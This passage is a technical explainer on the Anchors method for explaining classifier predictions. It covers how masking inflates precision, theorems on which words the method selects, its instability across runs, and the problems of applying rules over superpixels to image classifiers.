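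A rule with a precision of 95% can do this badly because Anchors masks only about half of the words outside the rule. A three-word rule for a 250-word review is therefore tested alongside roughly 120 other words from the same review. If the review contains ten favourable words and any one of them is enough for a positive label, at least one survives in 99.9% of the copies, whichever words the rule fixes, so even the rule {the} would pass. If all the other words were masked, no favourable words would remain to support the positive label.

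Anchors does not guarantee that its words are enough on their own, so these results do not show that the method violates its own definition. The check also uses BERT's mask token in place of "UNK". But a reader who sees three highlighted words will naturally think they account for the prediction, and in most of these cases the label also depended on the rest of the review. A similar dependence on other words may explain why Anchors did worse than random search in experiments by Hase and colleagues. They kept between 5% and 50% of the words, removed the others and measured the change in BERT's confidence. On SNLI, confidence fell by 12 percentage points with the words Anchors chose and rose by about 1.5 points with the best of many randomly chosen sets. Random search also did better on the other four datasets they report in full, with the same amount of computation.

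To preserve a label reliably, the self-explaining BERT kept 29% of each film review when the rest was masked and 50% when random words replaced the rest. Bassan and colleagues suggest that random words make the task harder because they can push the prediction towards the other label, as the replacements probably did in Seldon's example. The sets of kept words may be larger than necessary, because the model was trained to balance brevity against reliability. With masking, checking one set takes a single run of the model, but Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set is still NP-complete for neural networks.

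The Anchors method can also be very slow on long texts. It failed to finish within ten minutes for 20% of the film reviews when it replaced words with the placeholder, and for 12% when it replaced them with similar words.

Larger language models make this worse. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) ran Anchors on Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, as a baseline for their own faster search. Llama classified short extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. On average, an anchor had 4.3 words and a coverage of 0.10, and took 513 seconds to compute, compared with 32 seconds for a random forest on the same task. At that rate, explaining the experiment's 2,100 texts one after another would take more than twelve days.

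Some of the rules behind these averages are probably long. If each word is masked with probability 1/2, a rule of 4.3 words has a coverage of about 0.05, half the reported average. A mixture of short and long rules would explain the difference. For example, a rule of two words and one of seven have an average length of 4.5 and an average coverage of 0.13. The rules may also be less reliable than the threshold of 0.95 suggests, because Yu, Liu and Zhang set the accepted risk δ at 0.6. By their definition, a rule then needs only a 40% probability of reaching the threshold.

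They also tested Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters. Its anchors had an average coverage of 0.17 for film reviews and 0.50 for news articles sorted by topic. With default masking, a one-word anchor has a coverage of 0.50, so one word was probably often enough to determine the topic. The word "touchdown" may be enough to identify an article about sport, but a reviewer's opinion of a film is rarely clear from one word.

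The effect of masking on models such as Llama and Gemma is less clear. BERT was trained to fill in gaps marked by its mask token, but Llama and Gemma were trained to predict the next word and process "UNK" as an odd string of letters. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes distorted predictions as a fundamental risk of testing parts of an input on a model not designed for missing data. It adds that the effect of removing a word from a language model's input often depends on the word's position, however it is removed. The paper's proposed correction adjusts the model's raw output scores, which companies often withhold from people who use their models over the internet. Without those scores, users can still run Anchors, which needs only the labels, but they cannot apply the correction.

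## What has been proved about the words Anchors selects?

Nobody can list the words that matter to a network like BERT, so experiments on such models can't show whether an anchor contains the right ones. Lopardo and colleagues studied classifiers whose formulas show which words matter, and worked out which of those words Anchors should select. For a classifier that adds up word weights, they found that Anchors selects the words with the largest weights first. They also proved that an anchor can leave out a word the prediction depends on because the review being classified repeats it too often.

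### Replacing the search with an exhaustive one

The search inside Anchors is hard to analyse because its result depends on random samples and on which candidates are kept in each round. Lopardo and colleagues instead analysed exhaustive Anchors, an idealised version that examines every possible rule. It keeps the rules whose precision is at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerated error (0.05 by default), and selects the most precise of the shortest ones.

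They also assumed that the classifier receives each document as a TF-IDF vector, a common way to turn a text into numbers. The entry for word j in document z is

φ(z)_j = m_j · v_j, with v_j = ln((N + 1)/(N_j + 1)) + 1

Here m_j is the number of times the word appears in the document, N is the number of documents in the training corpus, and N_j is the number of those that contain the word. The factor v_j, the inverse document frequency, is larger for rarer words. In a corpus of 1,000 reviews, v_j is 1 for a word found in every review, 3.3 for a word found in 100, and 7.2 for a word found in only one. Word order does not matter, and masking a word is the same as deleting it.

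The first theorem gives conditions under which estimated precisions lead to the same anchor as exact ones. The anchor selected using exact precisions must have a precision of at least 1 − ε/4, and every other anchor of the same length that meets the threshold must have at most 1 − 3ε/4. If no estimate is wrong by more than δ, and δ is below ε/4, the estimates select the same anchor when the threshold is raised from 1 − ε to 1 − ε + δ. Without this increase, an overestimate could allow a shorter rule to pass when it should fail. With the default ε of 0.05, the selected anchor needs a precision of at least 0.9875, the others can have at most 0.9625, and the errors must stay below 0.0125.

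Sampling can achieve such small errors, but it needs many altered copies of the document. For a document of b words and n altered copies per rule, the probability that every estimate is within δ of the truth is at least 1 − 2^(b+1)·e^(−2nδ²). To keep all errors within 0.0125 with 95% confidence, this bound requires about 36,000 copies per rule for an 11-word review and about 307,000 for a 133-word review. The bound is conservative because it covers all possible rules at once. The theorem also excludes ties and near-ties between anchors, which are common.

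No theorem covers the shortcuts in the official search, so Lopardo and colleagues compared its output with that of an exhaustive search that used estimated precisions. They measured Jaccard overlap, the number of words that appear in both anchors divided by the number that appear in either. For a decision tree and a simple word test, the anchors were identical. For a logistic regression, a perceptron and a random forest, the overlap was 0.87 to 0.93 on short restaurant reviews but 0.68 to 0.75 on longer Yelp reviews. The theory of exhaustive search is therefore a better guide to the official search's anchors when texts are short.

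The differences arise partly because the official code does not pick the most precise of the shortest rules. The toy classifier from earlier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or both "not" and "bad". For a review that contains "good" three times, "bad" twice and "not" once, the rule {good} has a precision of 1. The rule {not} has a precision of 0.969, because the label changes only if masking removes all three copies of "good" and both copies of "bad". Both rules have one word and pass the threshold. Exhaustive Anchors always returns {good}, but the official code could return {not} as the reason for a positive label.

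### A needed word can disappear

Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors correctly selects {very, good}. Under the shorter rule {good}, "very" stays in the review with probability 0.5, so the rule's precision is only 0.5.

Repeating "very" changes this. Masking removes each copy independently with probability 1/2, so at least one of m copies survives with probability 1 − 2^(−m). With four copies, this probability is 0.9375, and {good} still fails. With five, it is 0.969, so {good} passes and replaces the longer rule. The explanation then omits "very", although the classifier still requires it.

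Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this by running the official code 100 times on each version of the review. The anchor usually contained both words when the review had four copies of "very", but most anchors did not contain "very" when it had five.

For a classifier that requires every word on a list, the precision of a rule is the product of 1 − 2^(−m_j) over the required words that the rule leaves out, where m_j is the number of times word j occurs in the document. The published theorem omits these counts from the product, but its proof includes them. The anchor leaves out the most repeated words first, as long as the product stays above the threshold. If two required words occur five times each, the rule cannot leave out both, because 0.969 × 0.969 is about 0.938, which is below the threshold. If they occur six times each, it can leave out both.

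The rule {good} is accurate for altered copies of this review, nearly all of which still contain "very". But most other reviews don't contain "very" five times, and the classifier rejects any review that has "good" without "very". A reader who applies the rule to such a review will be wrong, even though the rule's reported precision is about 0.97.

Lopardo and Garreau call this "not a desired behavior", especially because users do not control how many times a word must occur before it disappears from the rule. Users can, however, change that number indirectly through the precision threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.99 increases the number to seven. Lowering the masking probability to 0.2 has the opposite effect. A word that occurs only twice then still appears in 96% of copies, so the rule can omit it.

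Anchors can also omit a repeated word more easily when other words in the review can produce the same label. Suppose the classifier accepts a review that contains either "very" and "good" or "not" and "bad", and the review contains all four words. If only "very" is repeated, {good} needs only four copies of it, instead of five, to reach a precision of 0.953, because "not" and "bad" sometimes preserve the label when every "very" is removed.

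LIME avoids this problem because it deletes all occurrences of a word together. It gives equal weight to every word on a required list, however often each occurs. If Anchors masked words the same way, "very" would disappear from half of the sampled copies of the review, no matter how often the review repeated it, and {good} would never pass the precision threshold.

The problem should rarely arise in short texts. In the restaurant reviews, few words occur more than three times. Some words in the Yelp reviews occur more than ten times, although the average is 1.5 occurrences per word. The risk is greatest for long documents that repeat their key terms, such as a contract that uses the word "tenant" in every clause.

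### Which words come first in a linear classifier?

Many text classifiers give each word a coefficient and add up the results. A linear classifier of this kind labels a document positive when its score is above zero:

score = λ₀ + Σ λ_j v_j m_j

The coefficient λ_j is positive if word j supports a positive label and negative if it counts against one. The score starts at a fixed intercept λ₀, and each copy of word j adds λ_j v_j, where v_j is the word's inverse document frequency.

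Suppose the rule A fixes a_j of the m_j copies of each word. Coin tosses decide the rest, so the number of copies left in an altered document averages (m_j + a_j)/2, with a variance of (m_j − a_j)/4. The score is a sum of many independent terms, so it roughly follows a normal distribution. This gives the approximation

prec(A) ≈ Φ̄(L(A)), where

L(A) = [−λ₀ − ½ Σ λ_j v_j (m_j + a_j)] / √[¼ Σ λ_j² v_j² (m_j − a_j)]

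The sums run over the distinct words in the document, and Φ̄(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The numerator is minus the average score of the altered copies, and the denominator is the standard deviation of their scores. If L(A) is −2, the average score is two standard deviations above zero, and the precision is about 0.977.

Fixing a copy of a favourable word raises the average score by half of λ_j v_j and removes that copy's contribution to the spread. Both effects increase with λ_j v_j, so it is most useful to fix copies of the word with the largest value. The theorem is that exhaustive Anchors, run on this approximation, selects all the copies of the word with the highest λ_j v_j, then those of the next word, and so on until the rule passes, though it may need only some copies of the last word. The anchor never includes a word that counts against the prediction,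 which Lopardo and colleagues describe as reassuring.

The ranking depends on how much one copy of a word adds to the score, rather than on the word's total contribution. Suppose each copy of "superb" adds 3 points and each copy of "nice" adds 2, and that "superb" occurs once and "nice" five times. "Nice" contributes 10 points in total and "superb" only 3, but "superb" enters the rule first because each predicate fixes a single copy.

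The restriction to favourable words can hide part of how the classifier works. Lopardo and Garreau tested a logistic regression with a coefficient of +5 for "good", −1 for "love" and zero for every other word. LIME gave weight to both words, while Anchors returned only {good}. That anchor is correct in that "good" is sufficient for the label, but a reader would not learn from it that "love" counts against the label.

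### How accurate is the approximation?

Lopardo and colleagues prove a limit on the error of the normal approximation for rules that fix at most half of the document. When every word occurs once and all have equal weight, the limit is 7.15/√d, where d is the number of distinct words. For documents with fewer than 52 distinct words, the limit exceeds 1, which is already the largest possible error. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 requires more than 500,000 distinct words. Unequal weights raise the limit, by a factor of 1,000 if the largest weight is ten times the smallest.

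Their simulations show a much closer fit, even for short documents. But the theorem about word order applies to the approximation, and the error limit is too loose to prove that it also holds for the true precision of any realistic text.

Subercaseaux and colleagues later showed that fixing the most helpful features first is optimal for linear classifiers with coin-toss features, which fills this gap. Each copy of a word adds a fixed amount to the score, so we can treat every copy as a separate yes-or-no feature and apply the result to a document of any length.

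The idea behind the proof is to compare two rules that differ in one word. The first fixes "superb", worth 3 points, and the second fixes "nice", worth 2. In each case, a coin toss decides whether the other word stays. If it stays, the text contains both words and the scores are equal. If it is removed, the first rule leaves "superb" and the second leaves "nice", so the first has the higher score. Fixing the stronger word is therefore never worse.

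This argument needs no normal approximation, but it requires every word to have the same chance of being masked. Subercaseaux and colleagues say their method of choosing features fails when these chances differ. The argument also does not cover replacements chosen by a language model, which can add evidence of their own.

By default, the widely used Python library scikit-learn divides each TF-IDF vector by its length. Deleting one word then increases the values of the others, so the score is no longer a simple sum. Lopardo and colleagues derive a similar approximation for this case. They recover the same ranking of words when the intercept is zero, and conjecture that this ranking holds more widely. With a zero intercept, dividing by the length cannot change the sign of the score, so the label stays the same.

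### Ten words of equal weight

A small example shows what happens when no word is stronger than the others. Suppose a review contains ten favourable words, each occurring once and adding one point. One classifier has an intercept of −2.5, so it needs three of the words for a positive label. Another has an intercept of −5.5 and needs six. If a rule fixes k words, its precision follows from the same kind of binomial formula as in the majority vote:

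precision = P(Binomial(10 − k, 1/2) ≥ r − k), where r is the number of words needed

| Words fixed | Three needed: exact | Three needed: normal | Six needed: exact | Six needed: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.945 | 0.943 | 0.377 | 0.376 |
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.637 | 0.638 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.773 | 0.775 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.890 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.963 |

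The normal approximation is within 0.006 of the exact value throughout, although the proven error limit for ten words is a meaningless 2.26.

When three words are needed, any single word is an anchor with a precision of 0.98. One user might see {fresh} and another {friendly}. Neither explanation shows that nine other words would have done equally well, or that the classifier needs three favourable words. A review whose only favourable word is "fresh" would get a negative label, yet a reader could reasonably conclude from the anchor that "fresh" alone makes a review positive.

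When the prediction requires six words, the anchor contains five, one too few to guarantee the prediction. Its precision is still 0.969, because at least one of the five remaining words survives in 31 out of 32 copies. There are 252 equally good choices of five words.

The ordering theorem of Lopardo and colleagues applies to neither classifier. It requires all the values of λ_j v_j to differ, and here they are all equal. It also requires the intercept to be above −γ/2, where γ is the score of the original review. The first classifier meets this condition, since γ is 7.5 and the intercept of −2.5 is above −3.75. The second does not, since γ is 4.5 and the intercept of −5.5 is below −2.25. The result of Subercaseaux and colleagues has neither restriction, and it confirms that no other rule of the same length is more precise.

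The choice of anchor is more arbitrary for the prediction with the larger margin, which needs fewer words. If the software picks among the valid anchors at random, two runs overlap by 0.10 on average when three words are needed and by 0.35 when six are. In real classifiers, words have different weights, so exhaustive Anchors would pick the strongest word. The official code has no such tie-break and may return any word that passes.

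### Why an ignored word can appear

Exhaustive Anchors should never include in a rule a word that the classifier ignores. Removing such a word shortens the rule without changing its precision, so the longer rule can't be among the shortest rules that are precise enough. Lopardo and colleagues prove this for any classifier based on TF-IDF vectors. A minor exception is a classifier that labels everything positive. It ignores every word, but exhaustive Anchors must still include one because it doesn't allow empty rules.

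The official code does not have this property. Lopardo and colleagues ran it 100 times on a review containing the word "indie". The classifier was a logistic regression with a coefficient of zero for that word, yet four of the ten most frequent anchors included it. These anchors did not come up often, but any user who received one would have been misled about what the classifier uses. The researchers attribute such anchors entirely to the search procedure.

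The ten-word example shows how this could happen. Suppose the review has an eleventh word, "indie", that has no effect on the classifier, which keeps its prediction whenever at least three of the other ten words remain. The rule {indie} then has the same precision as the empty rule, 0.945, and should narrowly miss the 0.95 threshold. But in a sample of 1,000 altered copies, its estimated precision would reach 0.95 more than a quarter of the time. Useless rules come closer to passing as the prediction becomes more confident.

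The two faults therefore need different remedies. Larger samples and a better search would keep "indie" out of the anchor, but they would not bring back "very" in the earlier example. There, {good} has a precision of 0.969 on the altered copies, so a perfect search would return it every time.

### Do real anchors contain the predicted words?

Lopardo and colleagues first tested the predicted order by gradually lowering the intercepts of trained linear classifiers. This made each positive label harder to preserve, so the anchors needed more words, and these joined in the predicted order. Words with similar values were harder to separate. In one review, "great" had a value of 207 and "amazing" 192, and they appeared in anchors about equally often.

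They then ran the official code ten times on each positively classified document from three collections of reviews. They measured the overlap between each anchor of k words and the k words with the highest λ_j v_j. They did the same for neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers. A network has no fixed coefficients, so they instead used the partial derivative of its output with respect to each word's TF-IDF value, which measures how fast the output changes as that value increases.

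| Classifier | Documents | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | All | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | Confidence below 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 3-layer network | All | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3-layer network | Confidence below 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 10-layer network | All | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| 10-layer network | Confidence below 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
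| 20-layer network | All | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 20-layer network | Confidence below 0.75 | – | – | 0.74 |

(A dash marks a combination with no reported value.)

The theory predicts anchors well when the classifier's confidence is low. On Yelp, the overlap for logistic regression is 0.80 for the least confident predictions but 0.35 across all predictions, so it must be lower than 0.35 for the confident ones. Lopardo and colleagues explain that a confident prediction stays the same when many words are removed, so the code can return any of many valid anchors. The longer reviews on Yelp and IMDB probably reduce the overlap further, since they contain more interchangeable words.

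Lopardo and Garreau had earlier run a similar test, but ranked words by their total contribution, λ_j v_j m_j. The overlap with anchors was 0.67 on the restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB. Ranking by single copies gave higher overlaps of 0.69, 0.35 and 0.32, and the difference is smallest for the restaurant reviews, where few words repeat. This fits the theory, although the two sets of figures come from separate experiments.

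If confident predictions have many valid anchors, repeated runs on the same document should select different ones. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, measured this while testing their new method, FRED. They explained each document several times and calculated the average overlap between the first explanation and the later ones. The classifiers included RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

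| Classifier | Texts | Anchors | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Restaurant reviews | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| DistilBERT | Film reviews | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | Yelp reviews | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Decision tree | Tweets | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | Tweets | 0.49 | 0.97 |

Anchors was less stable than LIME in five of the six tests. For the random forest on tweets, anchors from two runs shared about half their words on average, by this measure. SHAP gave identical explanations every time.

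DistilBERT is the exception, but its perfect score doesn't mean the explanations are good. Removing the anchor from a film review lowered the model's confidence by only 0.003 on average. Removing the words LIME chose lowered it by 0.019, though this comparison favours LIME because its explanations contained 29% of the text and the anchors only 4%. An arbitrary choice can also be repeatable. If nearly every rule passes, a program that keeps the first one it tries will return the same useless rule each time.

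The selected words mattered more on shorter texts. Removing the anchor from a restaurant review lowered RoBERTa's confidence by 0.54, while removing an equally long LIME explanation lowered it by 0.53. For the random forest on tweets, removing the anchor lowered confidence by 0.28, and removing a LIME explanation of the same length lowered it by 0.38.

### Beyond linear classifiers

The theorems apply to classifiers that ignore word order. The networks in the experiments also took TF-IDF vectors as input, so the results do not extend to BERT, which processes words in context.

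There is no proof even for those simpler networks. Lopardo and colleagues argue that a network behaves almost linearly close to the original document, and conjecture that the same word order holds for any differentiable classifier. But a derivative describes only the effect of small changes, and masking half of the words is a large one. The overlaps in the table suggest that the prediction is often right anyway. When it is, someone with access to the network could predict the anchor from its derivatives without running the search.

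Similar theorems exist for FRED, which looks for the smallest set of words whose removal lowers the classifier's average confidence by a chosen fraction, 15% by default. For linear classifiers, Lopardo and colleagues prove that FRED selects words in the same order as Anchors. For a classifier that requires every word on a list, FRED selects only the word with the fewest copies, because removing that word is enough to change the label. In a review with two copies of "very" and one of "good", FRED would select only "good". Anchors would select both, though in other cases it can also miss words the classifier needs.

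Extending the theory to more complex classifiers is difficult. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) still describes the linear case as the main positive result on finding small rules that allow exceptions. Its own theorems concern explanations made of weights and do not predict which words Anchors will choose.

The theorem of Günther and colleagues about decision trees covers tables rather than text, and concerns what an anchor reveals rather than which anchor the method selects. Rules with a precision of exactly 1 are an exception to the theorem. They are informative even when the tree can have any depth, because they identify a region where the label is certain. On text, requiring a precision of 1 would also keep "very" in the rule however often the review repeated it. But it would make rules longer. The ten-word classifier that needs three words would get an anchor of three words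 instead of one. Sampling alone also could not confirm that a rule never fails, since a rule that fails in one copy out of 10,000 would pass a test on 1,000 copies about 90% of the time.

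## Why are rules over image patches hard to read?

A text anchor such as {not, bad} consists of words, so a reader can repeat it and look for the same words in another review. Images have no such ready-made units. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels has almost 90,000 pixels, and changing one rarely changes the label. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore divided photographs into superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. Each predicate in an image rule requires one patch to keep its original content.

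Several algorithms can draw the patches. SLIC, for example, spreads a chosen number of centres over the image and assigns each pixel to the centre closest in colour and position. It then recalculates the centres and repeats both steps until the patches stop changing. Ribeiro and colleagues used another algorithm, quick shift. Seldon's guide to Anchors offers both and advises users to tune the settings, because poor patches lead to explanations that nobody can interpret. Its example divides a picture of a Persian cat into about 15 patches, which already allows 32,768 rules.

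To test a rule, Ribeiro and colleagues made composites that kept the rule's patches and showed a different photograph everywhere else. Seldon's Alibi library can do the same, but if the user supplies no other photographs, it fills each altered patch with that patch's average colour.

### The beagle

The example in the 2018 paper is a photograph that the neural network Inception v3 labelled "beagle". The anchor consists of several patches showing parts of the dog. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that the network uses various parts of the dog to determine its breed. The anchor shows that the network didn't need the original background, but some set of background patches might also have been enough, so we can't conclude that the background was irrelevant.

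Ribeiro and colleagues display several of the composites that the network labels "beagle" with a probability above 90%, and admit that they look bizarre. The dog has no legs, or it is underwater, in the sky or attached to a human body. People would consider these details decisive, but they hardly affect the network's prediction, and a reader who saw only the highlighted patches would not learn this.

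Inception v3 was not trained on such collages, so its predictions on them may reveal little about how it classifies ordinary photographs. The same problem arises with masked text. Ribeiro and colleagues list this among the method's limitations. They say the altered images led to some insight but "cannot be used for comparison of explanations across images".

### What a patch rule leaves unsaid

A predicate on a table or a text, such as "age above 37", can be read aloud, but a patch is only a set of pixel positions labelled with an arbitrary number. Readers have to look at it and decide what it shows. One person may see "a beagle's ear" and another "brown fur next to white fur", so they will expect different things of the next photograph. Sometimes no description fits, because the algorithms that draw patches don't identify objects. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that a single superpixel can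 contain parts of several objects.

Even a patch that everyone describes the same way belongs to one picture. Taken literally, the beagle rule applies only to images with exactly the same pixels in the same places. It would not apply to a photograph taken from slightly further left. The patches of two photographs don't correspond either, and *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) notes that even their number depends on the image as well as the algorithm. Readers therefore lose the main advantage of rules over LIME's weights, which is knowing which other inputs an explanation covers.

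The coverage figure hides this problem. If each patch changes with probability 1/2, a rule of three patches has a coverage of 0.125, the same as a three-word rule on masked text. This means the rule applies to one in eight collages made from a single photograph, not to one in eight photographs. It applies to practically no other photograph.

### Different patches, different rule

The segmentation settings can change a rule's length and coverage even when the classifier stays the same. Suppose a network's prediction of "beagle" depends only on the dog's head. If the software divides the photograph into 15 patches and the head is one of them, the anchor has one predicate and a coverage of 1/2. If the software divides it into 150 patches and the head takes up ten, a rule that fixes the head highlights the same pixels but has ten predicates and a coverage of about 1/1,000.

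Patches can also fall in the wrong place. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) explains a network's label for a "keep right" traffic sign photographed against strong light. The light distorted the segmentation, and the anchor included an area outside the sign. A regular grid avoids this, but *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) argues that a fixed grid of 7 by 7 squares may miss some sufficient sets.

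The best measurements of this effect come from methods that give patches weights. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, split such methods into steps and recombined the steps in over 300 ways. They tested each combination on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. To score an explanation, they covered the image step by step, once starting with the least important pixels and once with the most important, and compared how well the original prediction held up in the two cases. The segmentation had a significant effect on the scores. The formula for the weights, which most papers concentrate on, made little difference. With the largest random samples, the average scores for four formulas lay between 24.0 and 25.8.

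*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) tested six explanation methods under different settings, such as 50 versus 150 superpixels, and found that all six gave inconsistent results. None of these experiments used Anchors, but Anchors starts from the same kind of patches. A rule is probably more fragile than a set of weights, because it either includes a patch or leaves it out.

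### Different fill, different rule

The fill also affects which patches a rule needs. If the software replaces a patch with its average colour, a patch of clear sky hardly changes, so the search can't test whether the network relies on it. Laying another photograph over the sky does test this, but the result then depends on which photographs the user supplies. An ear might be enough to identify a beagle if those photographs are landscapes, but the rule could need more of the animal if they show other dogs.

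David, Keane and Noh (2019), in *GANchors*, measured how the fill affects Anchors. They distrusted explanations based on collages, so they used a generative adversarial network, a program trained to produce new images resembling its training data. For each rule, they searched for generated images that roughly matched the rule's patches, then pasted the original patches on top. They tested this on a handwritten-digit classifier that was 99% accurate, using one image of each digit, 15 patches per image and three runs.

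| Fill | Patches in the anchor | Precision | Minutes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another digit image | 4.2 | 0.982 | 0.08 |
| Generated image | 1.87 | 0.987 | 4.46 |
| Generated image, faster search | 1.63 | 0.993 | 1.62 |

With the same classifier and number of patches, the more realistic fill cut the average rule from over four patches to under two. On text, by contrast, replacements from a language model made Seldon's rules longer. This is probably because fixed patches determine more of the rest of a digit than fixed words determine of the rest of a sentence. Given a typical curve from a handwritten 2, a realistic generator will usually draw another 2, whereas a sentence that contains "exercise" can still praise or condemn a film.

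David and colleagues concede that this weakens the explanation. The highlighted patch may only be enough for the generator to restore the parts of the image that the classifier uses. Their shorter rules describe realistic digits more faithfully, but a reader can't tell how much of a rule comes from the classifier and how much from what the generator has learned about digits.

### Pixels that are enough for the network but not for people

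Even with better patches and a better fill, a rule might still be hard to read, because what is enough for the network may mean nothing to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used individual pixels instead of patches. They started with the whole image and repeatedly masked the pixel whose masking reduced the network's confidence least, until only the most useful pixels remained.

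Their first dataset was CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and birds. Keeping 5% of an image leaves about 51 pixels. The table shows the accuracy of three networks trained on full images:

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
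| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

The networks did almost as well with the selected pixels as with the full images, and their average confidence was slightly higher. Four people who tried to classify 100 of the reduced images were right 19.2% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. People classify the full images with about 94% accuracy.

Feng and colleagues had seen something similar with questions reduced to the word "did", and attributed it to overconfidence. Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels carry real information about the classes. They trained new networks on only the selected 5% of pixels, and accuracy was 92.5% to 95.0% on test images reduced in the same way. Networks trained on random pixels reached 50% to 54%.

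The way the pixels were chosen limits what this experiment can show. The original network selected the pixels that best supported its own prediction, so their positions could reveal that prediction, and a new network could learn to read it from them. Networks trained on full images were much less accurate on the selected pixels. One ResNet18 reached 94.8% accuracy on the pixels chosen for it, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. A set of pixels can therefore explain one network faithfully and still tell us little about another with the same architecture and training data.

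On ImageNet's larger photographs, Inception v3 needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to keep its confidence at 90% or more. Many of these pixels lay near the edges of the image. For a pizza, they traced the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky. The same architecture seemed to recognise a beagle by its parts, but that rule may look tidy partly because it was built from patches. An anchor highlights a whole patch even if only a few dozen scattered pixels inside it determine the label, so the reader sees an ear rather than those pixels.

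Researchers sometimes choose patches because they look tidier than individual pixels. *Learning Conformal Explainers for Image Classifiers* (2025) uses superpixels because its sufficient sets of individual pixels can be highly fragmented. Carter and colleagues warn against favouring explanations that look sensible, because a faithful explanation should look like nonsense when the network relies on nonsense.

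### How much of an image do newer networks need?

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, compared 15 networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Their program, ReX, splits a photograph into four random parts, blanks out every combination of them, and subdivides the parts that preserve the label. It repeats this 20 times from different starting points, ranks the pixels by how much they contributed, and adds them to a blank image in that order until the original label returns. The table shows the range over the three networks of each type, with accuracy measured on the 500 photographs that had known labels:

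| Type of network | Share of the image needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNext | 5.0–8.1% | 88.0–89.4% |
| EVA | 5.4–7.0% | 89.0–89.4% |
| ViT | 9.9–15.6% | 87.2–90.0% |
| ResNet | 13.4–14.4% | 82.8–84.2% |
| Inception | 23.0–25.0% | 80.0–84.0% |

Larger networks tended to need fewer pixels. Kelly and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of overfitting, but also that a network needing few pixels copes well with blanked-out images. We can't tell from the number of pixels alone whether a small set reflects a weakness or a strength. Networks also differed in which pixels they needed. For one photograph of a seashell, most needed the upper part of the shell, while a ResNet needed a small area that did not overlap with it.

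Kelly and colleagues mostly avoid calling these sets explanations, because many are so small that it is not obvious what a person could learn from them. They also note that the network's confidence in the label can be very low when it is given only the selected pixels.

The size of a set is not a reliable sign of error either. All 15 networks needed more pixels, on average, for photographs they misclassified than for those they got right. Carter and colleagues found the reverse on CIFAR-10. The results may differ because Carter and colleagues required a fixed level of confidence, while ReX only requires the original label to stay in first place.

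*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) suggests that sufficient pixels can transfer between networks better than the CIFAR-10 results imply. It selected 10% of each photograph's pixels for one network and showed them to another of a different type. The second network retained 53.6% of the class probability, compared with 58.8% for the first. But a random 10% of the pixels retained 43.9%, whereas random pixels had been useless in Carter and colleagues' test. The way the missing pixels were filled in probably explains much of this difference. Carter and colleagues set them to a constant, while the 2026 study used a technique called ROAD to estimate them from their neighbours, so a scattering of random pixels was enough to restore a blurred version of the whole picture.

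One photograph can also have many sufficient sets. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) collects as many as its search can find. Each is a set of superpixels that keeps at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred, and no smaller set within it does the same. An anchor shows only one of these sets, as it does for text.

### Pixel sets with a guarantee

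All of these sets depend on a particular fill. To test what happens when the fill varies, Wu and colleagues generated anchors for 100 handwritten digits and 100 traffic signs, then laid other images from the same dataset over everything outside each anchor. After ten overlays each, 85 of the digit anchors and 72 of the sign anchors had kept their label every time. After 1,000 overlays, only 37 digit anchors and 15 sign anchors had. In one case, the classifier changed its label for a "keep right" sign to "yield" with 99.92% confidence.

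Like the search for counterexamples on tables, this test is much stricter than the definition of an anchor. A rule with a precision of exactly 0.95 has a 60% chance of surviving ten overlays and less than a 1% chance of surviving 100. Since 52 of the digit anchors survived 100 overlays, many were more precise than the threshold requires.

Wu and colleagues' system, VeriX, explains a prediction with a set of pixels. It guarantees that the label stays the same as long as those pixels keep their values and no other pixel changes by more than ε, a fraction of the full brightness range. VeriX checks pixels one at a time, from the least to the most influential, and frees a pixel to change if a solver can prove that the label will stay the same. Otherwise, the pixel joins the explanation, and the solver supplies an altered image with a different label as proof.

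| | Handwritten digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 |
| Largest change allowed (ε) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pixels in the VeriX set | 180.6 | 357.0 |
| Pixels in the anchor | 494.9 | 557.7 |
| Time for VeriX | 175 seconds | 854 seconds |
| Time for Anchors | 13 seconds | 26 seconds |

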